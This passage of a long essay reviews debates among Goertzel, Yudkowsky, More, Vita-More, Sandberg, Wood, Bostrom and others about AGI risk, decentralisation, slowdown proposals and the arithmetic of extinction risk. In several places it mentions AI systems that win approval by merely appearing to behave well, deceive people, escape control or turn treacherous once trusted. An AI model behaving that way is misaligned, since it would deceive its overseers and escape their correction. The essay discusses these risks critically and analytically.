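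Goertzel and Pitt's second reason was that human goals come and go and people often abuse power, so they thought it safer not to model an AGI's goals on human ones. They wanted to write a few stable "top goals" into an AGI and let it work out subgoals for itself, but warned that it might still act against its written goals. In their experiments at the time, the goals of an OpenCog game character included keeping up its energy, reducing uncertainty and finding company. They had not chosen any of these to promote friendliness.

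By 2015, Goertzel had embraced open-ended intelligence, in which goals change as a mind develops. This fits badly with stable goals, but the 2023 paper says Hyperon should have both. In his 2026 essay *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel says he designed Hyperon's goal system to help it keep its goals while it modifies itself. That is close to what Yudkowsky had long wanted, though Goertzel's design comes without a proof.

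The third reason was upbringing. Goertzel and Pitt matched kinds of memory to kinds of moral learning. Memory of past episodes, for example, lets an AGI judge a situation by comparing it with earlier ones, while memory for skills lets it form good habits by imitation. They would teach the AGI to share with its peers before explaining justice in the abstract. Human players in a game world would be its teachers, and it would start out wanting their approval. AI companies now also train language models on human approval. In either case, the learner may discover that it can win approval by merely appearing to behave well. Readable memories might help a teacher notice this but wouldn't prevent it.

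An AGI's teachers must also decide whose values to teach. In 2004 Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Goertzel and Pitt wanted people to work this out themselves through long discussions between opponents, though they worried that Twitter was training people to do the opposite. Their model was a method in which people with opposed views imagine possible futures together in detail. It had helped South Africans negotiate the end of apartheid.

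Their last recommendation was to build AGI sooner. They argued that AGI would develop slowly enough on slow computers for ethics to keep up, whereas on later, faster hardware, people who cared little about ethics could rush ahead by brute force. If they were right, much of that opportunity has gone, because computers are now far more powerful and OpenCog did not produce an AGI while they were slow.

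### Proofs of safety

None of the nine ways offers a guarantee, and Goertzel still doubted that anyone could prove an AGI friendly.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a mathematical model of how an AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI meets the specification. Stephen Omohundro, whose work on AI drives Goertzel had criticised, was a co-author. In May 2024, Goertzel replied with a post titled "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept".

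His earlier objections, about physics and about defining friendliness, apply to the first two parts. A proof gives little assurance if it relies on a wrong model or on a specification that leaves out something people care about. But the proposed guarantees are "quantitative" and can allow for some uncertainty. For an AI with a limited job, such as running a power grid, an imperfect guarantee could still be much better than none.

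### SingularityNET and the ASI Alliance

Goertzel founded SingularityNET in 2017 as an online marketplace for AI. Developers offer services on it, and customers pay in the network's cryptocurrency token. He wants the network to eventually let AGI run on many people's computers with "no central owner or controller". A blockchain, a record kept in sync across many computers, would track payments and decisions.

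In 2024 SingularityNET joined two other blockchain projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, in the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance, and the three agreed to merge their tokens. Cudos, which rents out computing power, joined later that year. Ocean Protocol left in October 2025. According to *The Path to Robust deAGI*, SoCal Linux Expo's announcement of a talk by Goertzel, the alliance aims to combine Hyperon with community-owned computing centres and a new blockchain, ASI:Chain. In 2026 Goertzel was still describing ASI:Chain as coming "soon".

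Token holders vote on some major decisions, including the merger, which they approved. But anyone can buy tokens, so voting by token tends to favour the rich, and running a system on thousands of computers doesn't by itself distribute power over it. Goertzel has a good deal of that power as SingularityNET's chief executive, and according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, he also leads TrueAGI and the OpenCog Foundation.

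Goertzel's argument about the safest route to AGI therefore favors his own products. He admits that he has his "own horse in the AGI race". Anthropic and OpenAI also have a stake in the race, so his interest is a reason to check his arguments rather than dismiss them.

### Does decentralisation make AI safer?

Goertzel and Pitt's case for openness began with distrust of elites. They argued that a secret project can fall to a coup, a thief or a defector, and that outsiders can find mistakes in an open one. They acknowledged that terrorists could copy an open AGI and turn it into something terrible, a danger Anders Sandberg has also warned about. But a lot of dangerous knowledge was already public, and terrorists made little use of it. Goertzel and Pitt thought this was because people who join terrorist groups seldom have the skill to turn published science into working technology.

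That was a reasonable answer in 2012, but AGI weakens it, because an AGI could supply the missing skill.

In 2026 Goertzel argued that OpenAI can't keep its models defensive, because whoever holds a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) can retrain it to attack. That is an even better argument against publishing the weights, since anyone could then retrain the model. Goertzel doesn't want an "uncoordinated free-for-all" of open models either, and he concedes that decentralisation isn't automatically safe. *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* proposes "cryptographic laterality", a technique meant to make a decentralised network hard to copy and modify. He therefore accepts that copying is a danger, but the harder his network is to copy, the less it resembles the open-source software he and Pitt admired.

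He also expects Hyperon to run on ordinary computers, without giant data centres. If it does, governments would have no large installation to inspect. He presents this as a problem for anyone hoping to enforce a pause, but it would be just as much of a problem for anyone trying to stop a terrorist.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow modern AI more than they design it. Training adjusts a network's numbers until it behaves as its makers want, but its makers can't see or choose the goals it picks up. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) makes the same case. It argues that AI won't stop at the human level, and gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which began training with no knowledge of the board game Go and within three days played better than any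 human. It also argues that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones. It concludes that something that powerful with the wrong goals would be lethal, so "the expected outcome is human extinction" unless governments prevent anyone from building it.

Goertzel answered in October 2025. He first repeated his 2010 complaint that Yudkowsky treats a possible disaster as nearly certain. But the book gives reasons for considering it nearly certain, so Goertzel's reply depends on his more specific objections.

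Goertzel thinks Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that understands the universe deeply yet pursues its goals in an "utterly narrowminded" way. He considers this possible but sees no reason to expect it. He thinks a mind able to improve itself would tend towards nuance and good relationships with others. But MIRI's argument doesn't depend on the machine being narrow-minded, because a superintelligence with varied interests could still have no use for people.

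Goertzel's old point that nobody will pick an AGI at random is stronger, and he now adds that an AGI's first jobs will shape it. He would give it work in education, healthcare and science, and he distrusts systems built to predict the next word, maximise a company's profits or win wars. This puts him closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's book than he seems, because, as one reader of his essay pointed out, they predict disaster from AI built with "anything remotely like current technologies". Goertzel is building Hyperon very differently from today's language models, and the book's argument is weaker against it to the extent that people can read and choose its goals.

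He adds that AGI is less likely to have narrow, destructive goals if thousands or millions of people help to build and govern it. This would help against a selfish owner, but not if the wrong goals come from the training itself, because a million well-meaning people using the same method would get the same result. Open-source software is often safer because many people can read the code, but they can't learn a neural network's goals by reading its weights.

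In 2026 Goertzel lowered the target for AGI, arguing that it need not share all human values as long as it never does people terrible harm and is disposed to help. He calls the first condition "acatastrophe". If he is right, more kinds of AGI would be acceptable than Yudkowsky's view of fragile values suggests. Acatastrophe is still demanding, since a superintelligence would have to understand what people would count as terrible harm and keep caring about avoiding it however much the system changes.

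Goertzel worries more about the years between the first AGI and superintelligence. Rich countries might pay a basic income to people who lose their jobs, but he asks who would pay it in the Central African Republic. He fears terrorism and "fascist crackdowns", and an AGI developing amid them. He also thinks talk of doom could drive development underground or give a few companies control of it. These concerns are serious, but they don't settle whether Yudkowsky is right, because a true warning can also have bad effects.

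### The call to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the leading AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed him, the White House objected, and Beijing accused Amodei of fearmongering.

Two days later, Goertzel (2026) published *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*. He found much of what the companies were saying reasonable, including that they were not being careful enough. But he thought their sincere worry was mixed with self-interest and elitism. He argued that evolution gave people both selfish and group-minded motives, and that life among strangers put the two further out of balance. In his view, people avoid the pain of this conflict by telling themselves flattering stories about why they act. He included himself, saying that grandiosity had overtaken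 him more than once.

This may be true of Amodei, but it would also be true of nearly everyone else. A person with mixed motives can still be right that AI should slow down.

Goertzel's practical objections are better. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he points out that Anthropic's idea of a verified pause assumes that advanced AI needs huge, visible training runs. Anthropic compares a pause to nuclear arms control but admits that such treaties took decades to build and that "we don't have that long". Goertzel adds that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, makes poor countries richer. He and Pitt had predicted in 2012 that once human-level AGI looked near, some countries would keep developing it whatever others did, because the benefits would be too obvious. The reactions from Washington and Beijing fit that prediction.

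### Language models in 2026

Goertzel has long said that language models are not the way to reach AGI. He wrote in January 2023 that ChatGPT was "perhaps just a teensy bit" of progress towards human-level AGI, and in October 2024 he called OpenAI's o1 a big step, "but not exactly towards AGI". The 2023 Hyperon paper says that language models struggle with the long chains of reasoning needed for groundbreaking theorems, partly because they mostly recycle what people already know.

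That is no longer true. AI systems from Anthropic and Google produced a rapid series of mathematical proofs in late 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that one of them settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved it together, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

Those lines are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Goertzel could fairly say that this joins a neural network to symbolic logic, as he has always recommended, although Lean was used only to check the proof.

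Hyperon has produced nothing comparable. The worked inferences in the 2023 paper are about as hard as the one about Plato. In 2026 Goertzel reported that his team's OmegaClaw agents were showing a remarkable ability to improve their own code, and he thought the team was "not far from" beating the big companies' language models in some practical ways. Because those companies have spent vastly more money, Hyperon's results don't show that its design is wrong, but they give an outsider little reason to believe in it.

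Goertzel's forecasts of when AGI would arrive look better than his forecasts of how. In July 2023 he estimated that it was three to seven years away, or 2026 to 2030 (SuperDataScience, *The (Short) Path to Artificial General Intelligence, with Dr. Ben Goertzel*, 2023). Early in 2024 he told Koetsier, in *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, that it would arrive between 2027 and 2032. By October 2025 he expected it around 2029, possibly a little sooner. The progress of 2026 makes these dates look reasonable, though it came mainly from systems he had dismissed. His forecast for his own project looks less accurate. *'Baby AGI' could be a reality in early 2025* (BillK, 2024) relays a news report in which Goertzel said that an early prototype framework for AGI could be running by 2025. Hyperon's software runs, but nothing it has done so far would persuade a sceptic that it is an early AGI.

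Goertzel's claim about values matters most to the dispute about doom. In a debate with Liron Shapira, a podcaster who takes AI doom seriously, he called the orthogonality thesis "dishonest" and said alignment was a matter of good parenting. In his reply to the book, he argued that more intelligent animals tend to be more compassionate, and that mammals are warmer than reptiles. He saw the same link in language models "to a limited extent", because training can influence how they behave.

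The comparison with animals is weak evidence about machines, because caring for their young may explain mammals' warmth better than intelligence does. Evidence from language models also counts against Goertzel's view. If developers can train the same kind of model to be kind or cruel, its values depend on its training rather than its intelligence, much as one would expect from the orthogonality thesis.

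Goertzel's own case against OpenAI supports the same conclusion. If whoever holds a model's weights can retrain it to attack without necessarily making it less intelligent, then its good behaviour doesn't come from its intelligence. And if values reliably improved with intelligence, each model should be safer than the one that helped to build it. But in the passage that Goertzel quotes, Anthropic warns that rare faults in models' values could compound as the models build their successors, until people "lose control of them".

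That is a warning about the worst case but doesn't show that intelligence makes values worse. Goertzel can also reply that he never trusted language models and that Hyperon would turn out better. Nobody can check the prediction about Hyperon until a Hyperon system is capable enough to do comparable harm.

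## More, Vita-More and the transhumanist camps, 2023 to 2026

Max More argued from trade-offs, probabilities and law because he had no AI system of his own to defend. In his 2023 essay "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity", he weighed the dangers of advanced AI against what people would lose without it, mainly the lives it might save from ageing. Mindplex reports that he made the same point in a January 2026 debate with Yudkowsky, saying that everyone is dying and that AGI could help.

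### Eight conditions or four routes

More's essay quoted the writer Rohit Krishnan's list of eight conditions that AI must meet to be a catastrophic threat. According to the list, it must have real intelligence, pursue goals of its own accord, be able to act in the world, escape control, be the only one of its kind, have an alien morality, improve itself and deceive people. If all eight must hold, multiplying their probabilities gives a very small overall probability.

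In *The rise of AI*, the British futurist David Wood (2023) objected that disaster could arrive in many ways. Someone might misconfigure or hack an AI. It might have a design flaw, meet a situation its makers hadn't foreseen, or interact badly with other AIs. He sorted such failures into four groups and said that their probabilities add up.

Some made-up numbers show how much this matters:

- If eight independent conditions each have a 50% chance, the chance that all of them hold is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%.
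- If four independent routes to disaster each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

Both calculations are correct, and a full estimate needs both, multiplying the probabilities of the steps within each route and then combining the routes. Wood's routes also involve some multiplication, since he thinks a catastrophe would take bad developments in at least two of his factors at once.

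The results also depend heavily on the assumption of independence. An AI that is intelligent and deceptive is harder to control, so Krishnan's conditions tend to occur together. If the first has a 50% chance and each of the others has a 90% chance once the earlier ones hold, the combined chance is about 24% instead of 0.4%. Wood's total would shrink for a similar reason if his routes shared a cause. Not every condition on Krishnan's list is necessary, because several hostile AIs could be as dangerous as one.

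More replied in a comment on Wood's post. He had felt uneasy about multiplying, and had then listed his own obstacles to AI doom in the essay without multiplying them. He accepted that Wood's approach "makes a lot of sense" for the full range of AI risks, but still thought a list of obstacles mostly suited the specific claim that AI will kill everyone. That was a real concession, but perhaps too small, because extinction could also come by more than one route.

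They disagreed about the law as well. More wanted courts to hold the creators and users of AI responsible through existing liability rules, product recalls, contracts and insurance. He pointed out that this would slow AI development compared with doing nothing, so Wood was wrong to suggest he wanted the benefits as fast as possible. But he opposed a central "Department of AI". He thought such agencies nearly always end up blocking useful things or serving the companies they regulate, and gave American nuclear regulation as a classic example.

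Wood distinguished between local harm, which people can learn from, and worldwide ruin, which calls for precautions. Liability law suits local harm much better, because the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only from damage that leaves someone able to sue. Insurance works earlier, because an insurer sets its price before the accident, but no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe. Even if More's distrust of regulators is justified, liability and insurance may not be enough to prevent such a catastrophe.

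### Brakes on the Singularity

Since 2002, More had expected superintelligence to come as a "surge" and not overnight. He returned to the idea in two 2025 essays in his newsletter, "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in June and "The Non-Singular Singularity" in August.

An unsigned forum post, *Okay, here are the answers to your questions*, appears to summarise the June essay. It lists several obstacles to rapid change besides the slow reorganisation of businesses, which More had already cited in 2002. Software for sharing sales leads works only if salespeople trust one another enough to give up their leads. Countries have different rules, and many people distrust new technology. A superintelligence would have to work within this economy and with these people. More also doubted that human-level AI would quickly become superintelligent, because processing information faster doesn't necessarily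 make harder problems easier to solve.

In August More asked whether people could keep technological change accelerating while avoiding an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself more intelligent. One reader doubted that change was accelerating. By this reader's figures, American productivity grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79% between 1985 and 2020. In what seems to be his answer, More agreed that economic growth was not speeding up. He added that AI might change that, "but so far we have seen no sign".

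Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?" (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Max More would have predicted this. Writing code is only one step in making a product that people want, and the other steps did not speed up nearly as much.

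Progress inside Anthropic, however, seems to have sped up. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to the company's internal data. In "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026" (November 2026), it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate closely.

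Google DeepMind gave two rather different accounts of its progress. Decrypt reported ("Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...", October 2026) that the company had seen no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior leaders, said in an interview soon afterwards that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases", November 2026).

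So More's brakes seem to work on the economy but less well on AI research. Doubling the rate of progress is far from a hard takeoff, and human organisations get in the way least on well-specified tasks. Still, the worry about a takeoff was always about what happens inside the laboratory, where the brakes look weakest.

### The debate of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Yudkowsky, More, Vita-More and Anders Sandberg met online for an unmoderated discussion organised by Humanity+. In *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) had invited people to hear "four longtime friends with different views". She complained that debate about AGI had narrowed to "total prohibition or unquestioned acceleration".

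In her Human+ AI Project, Vita-More argues that Yudkowsky is too absolute, treating a possibility as an inevitability and speculation as prediction. She considers the paperclip maximiser and the "black box", a system whose workings nobody can inspect, weak metaphors on which to base such a claim. She says they depict AI as having rigid goals and leave out the feedback, human oversight and adaptive design that shape real systems. She prefers to see alignment, the effort to make AI's goals compatible with ours, as adaptive, cooperative and open-ended.

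Yudkowsky stood by the absolute claim. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a summary of the recording, he pointed out that his book's title doesn't say AI "might maybe possibly kill you". He thought the four of them differed in their predictions but not their values.

He had a better answer about rigid goals. "Something with a thousand objectives, none of which is friendly to you", he said, will treat you much as a machine with one objective would. Bill Gates, for example, wants many different things, but he won't give you a billion dollars. This also answers More's question about why AIs with different training and starting points would all turn against humans. They could do so without sharing any goal, as long as they all lacked a lasting concern for people.

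But the reply assumes that none of the thousand objectives is friendly, and AI companies are trying to make some of them friendly. More also asked why AIs wouldn't make trade-offs or settle for "good enough" instead of pursuing their goals to the limit. Whether they would settle depends on what training puts into them, which is why Yudkowsky cares so much that AIs are black boxes.

Yudkowsky used "black box" to describe how developers build AI today, and he said his argument covers any method that opaque, not just language models. He had little faith in learning to read the internals of models still built this way. He compared it to playing a clever game against an alien whose mind you have learned to read, but who is smarter than you and keeps getting smarter. He thought developers would need a very different, "white box" technology to have a chance of things going well. Even then, he wouldn't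 trust the people now running AI companies to use it properly.

Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist writer who reviewed the recording for Mindplex, was not persuaded. He thinks all sufficiently complex systems, including other people, are black boxes to some degree. That is true, but people can guess a good deal about a stranger because the stranger also has a human brain, and they can't rely on that similarity with an AI.

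Vita-More's third objection is about what alignment means. Stellar Moments credits her with the phrase "bilateral alignment", though one of the event's opening speakers may have introduced it. Bilateral alignment means giving some weight to machines' preferences, even if nobody knows whether the machines are conscious. The argument is that all relationships involve some leeway, and people stop trading with someone who takes all the gains. Vita-More told the others that they were all good people who had known one another for decades, yet were "not aligned".

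It's a good remark, but the four of them can safely disagree because none of them could wipe out the rest. Yudkowsky's point about Gates is the closest to a reply in the published accounts. Being considerate towards someone far more powerful doesn't give that person a reason to be considerate in return. Two-way adjustment could work well with machines that already care about people or still need them, but it doesn't explain how to get machines that care, or what happens when machines stop needing people.

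Vita-More also asked Yudkowsky what he would do about people who built AI despite an agreement not to. He imagined the United States and China banning AI, North Korea defying the ban, and the two powers bombing North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons. Max More thought that preventing AI everywhere would take a global authoritarian regime, which he regards as an existential threat to freedom.

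Sandberg, who used to work at Oxford on the risks of future technology, took a position between them. He thought messy systems with changeable goals might be "approximately safe" behind many layers of imperfect protection, though he conceded that the protection will eventually fail. Safety engineers call this the Swiss cheese model, because an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up.

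He took treaties more seriously than More did, and noted that dull bureaucratic agreements often have great force. But AI keeps getting smaller and more efficient, while nuclear weapons need huge enrichment plants that inspectors can find. He suggested that AI might fall between nuclear weapons, which need control from above, and computer viruses, which antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep in check. Sandberg's more immediate worry was malicious people, and he said that he had come close to synthesising a bioweapon with a language model's help.

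More doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence at all. He said they were running out of good training data and had done nothing truly novel. The mathematical proofs of late 2026 have since refuted the second claim.

### How long should people now alive wait?

More's point about ageing raises a quantitative question: how much risk is it worth taking to get superintelligence sooner? Bostrom addressed it in a 2026 working paper, "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence". He considers only people alive now, whereas his earlier "Astronomical Waste" counted everyone who might ever live. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) reports that he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years.

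In the simplest model, people either launch superintelligence at once or never do. Suppose they would live another 40 years on average without it and 1,400 with it, unless AI kills everyone, which has probability p. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds whenever p is below about 97%. The humorous columnist Louis Cannon (2026) quoted this result in *READY, FIRE, AIM*, asked who could argue with it, and answered, "Surely not the tech companies."

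At 97%, nearly everyone would die early, and the average comes mostly from a small chance of an enormously long life. Many people would refuse that bet. The model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer.

Suppose 8 billion people are alive, about 0.7% of them die each year, and a successful AGI would end those deaths. Delaying AGI by a year would then lead to about 56 million deaths that it would have prevented. The delay would save lives on balance only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

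| | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Launch now, with a 10% risk of extinction | 800 million |
| Wait a year, and the risk falls to 9% | 771 million |
| Wait a year, and the risk falls only to 9.5% | 811 million |

On these assumptions, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about a year and a half, compared with more than ten million years in "Astronomical Waste". Almost all of the difference comes from whether future generations count.

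In Bostrom's fuller models, the best delay is usually months or a few years. If safety research moves very fast, the risk soon becomes low and there is little reason to wait longer. If it barely moves, waiting achieves little. Long delays make sense mainly when the risk starts high and safety research advances at a moderate pace.

He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers have real systems to test. He therefore advises reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for perhaps weeks or months before full deployment. He does not offer this as a policy. A real pause might push development into secrecy, intensify rivalry between states or become permanent.

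Beff Jezos, the pseudonymous leader of the effective accelerationists, praised Bostrom for joining their side, which wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Jezos was half right, since Bostrom often favours speed before AGI but would still stop before releasing it.

The example assumes that only AGI can end deaths from ageing. In *Removing the pressure to rush*, Wood (2026) rejects that assumption, though he doesn't discuss Bostrom's paper. He thinks scientists could solve ageing with existing biotechnology and today's AI. He also suspects that despair about ageing makes people more willing to gamble on superintelligence, and that visible progress would make them more careful.

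Wood is the part-time executive director of the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which is raising money to test this idea. Its researchers plan to give eight treatments to ordinary mice aged 18 months, which would normally live to about 30 months. They aim to at least double the time the mice have left. That would be like people of 50 who expect to reach 80 living to 110 instead. An earlier experiment with four treatments fell short of the target, but the treatments' benefits did add together.

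If Wood is right, far fewer people would die while waiting for AGI. He attributes about 70% of deaths to age-related disease. Without those deaths, the annual death rate in the example would fall from 0.7% to about 0.2%, so a year's delay would need to cut the risk by only about 0.2 percentage points to be justified. Bostrom agrees that if people could foresee a large fall in age-related decline, it might make sense to launch AGI as much as 50 years later, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is. Wood's own tentative timetable has treatments taking ten years off a person's biological age by 2040, which would help a great deal but would not end ageing.

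### What each camp would do

Prisco supports acceleration with "only a very tiny bit of caution", for reasons that don't depend on this arithmetic. He thinks many accelerationists hurry because they fear death and don't believe in an afterlife. He considers an afterlife possible, and supports acceleration because he sees creating superintelligent "mind children" as humanity's cosmic duty, so a medical breakthrough wouldn't change his mind.

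James Hughes, a sociologist on the left of the movement, has instead become more wary of AI. In 2010 the philosopher Nick Agar argued that radically enhanced humans would become an alien overclass, and that nobody had a duty to create beings who would replace or rule us. Hughes disagreed for fifteen years, but in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026) he says the argument works against superintelligent machines. He argues that even a benevolent power would threaten people's autonomy if they couldn't understand it.

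Hughes still supports enhancing humans because it happens gradually. A woman with a brain implant for dementia still votes, pays taxes and loves her family. But machine minds could be far stranger than anything evolution has produced, so he wants "a conservative immigration policy for machines". Democratic states would decide whether and how machines with wills of their own may emerge, and would expand their legal rights as they earned trust.

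Bostrom's treacherous turn is an obvious difficulty, since a machine might behave well only until it was let in. Hughes also says billionaires are already escaping democratic control. If so, it's unclear how democracies would stop them from building the machines or buying the best enhancements for themselves.

| Who | What they would do |
|---|---|
| Prisco and the effective accelerationists | Build superintelligence as fast as possible |
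| More | Let developers proceed, and make them pay for harm |
| Vita-More | Keep developing AI while people and machines adapt to each other |
| Sandberg | Rely on many layers of imperfect protection |
| Wood | Regulate by the scale of possible failure, and build no all-powerful AI until it is known to be safe |
| Hughes | Let democratic states decide which machine minds to admit, and slowly |
| Yudkowsky | Stop everyone from building superintelligence, by force if necessary |

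Yudkowsky has "some hope" for one old transhumanist project, making humans more intelligent. He said in the debate that many humans start out friendly, and that people can tell whether they have made someone smarter. But if a young AI says the right things, people still can't be sure what it will do once it is vastly smarter than its makers.

Yudkowsky was also fairly receptive to Sandberg's long-standing interest in copying human brains into software. Yudkowsky imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" copies who would alter one of themselves, watch what happened, and proceed from there. Sandberg admits that this route is slow and messy and takes a lot of computing power. Unless something held them back, AI developers would probably reach superintelligence long before brain copying was ready.
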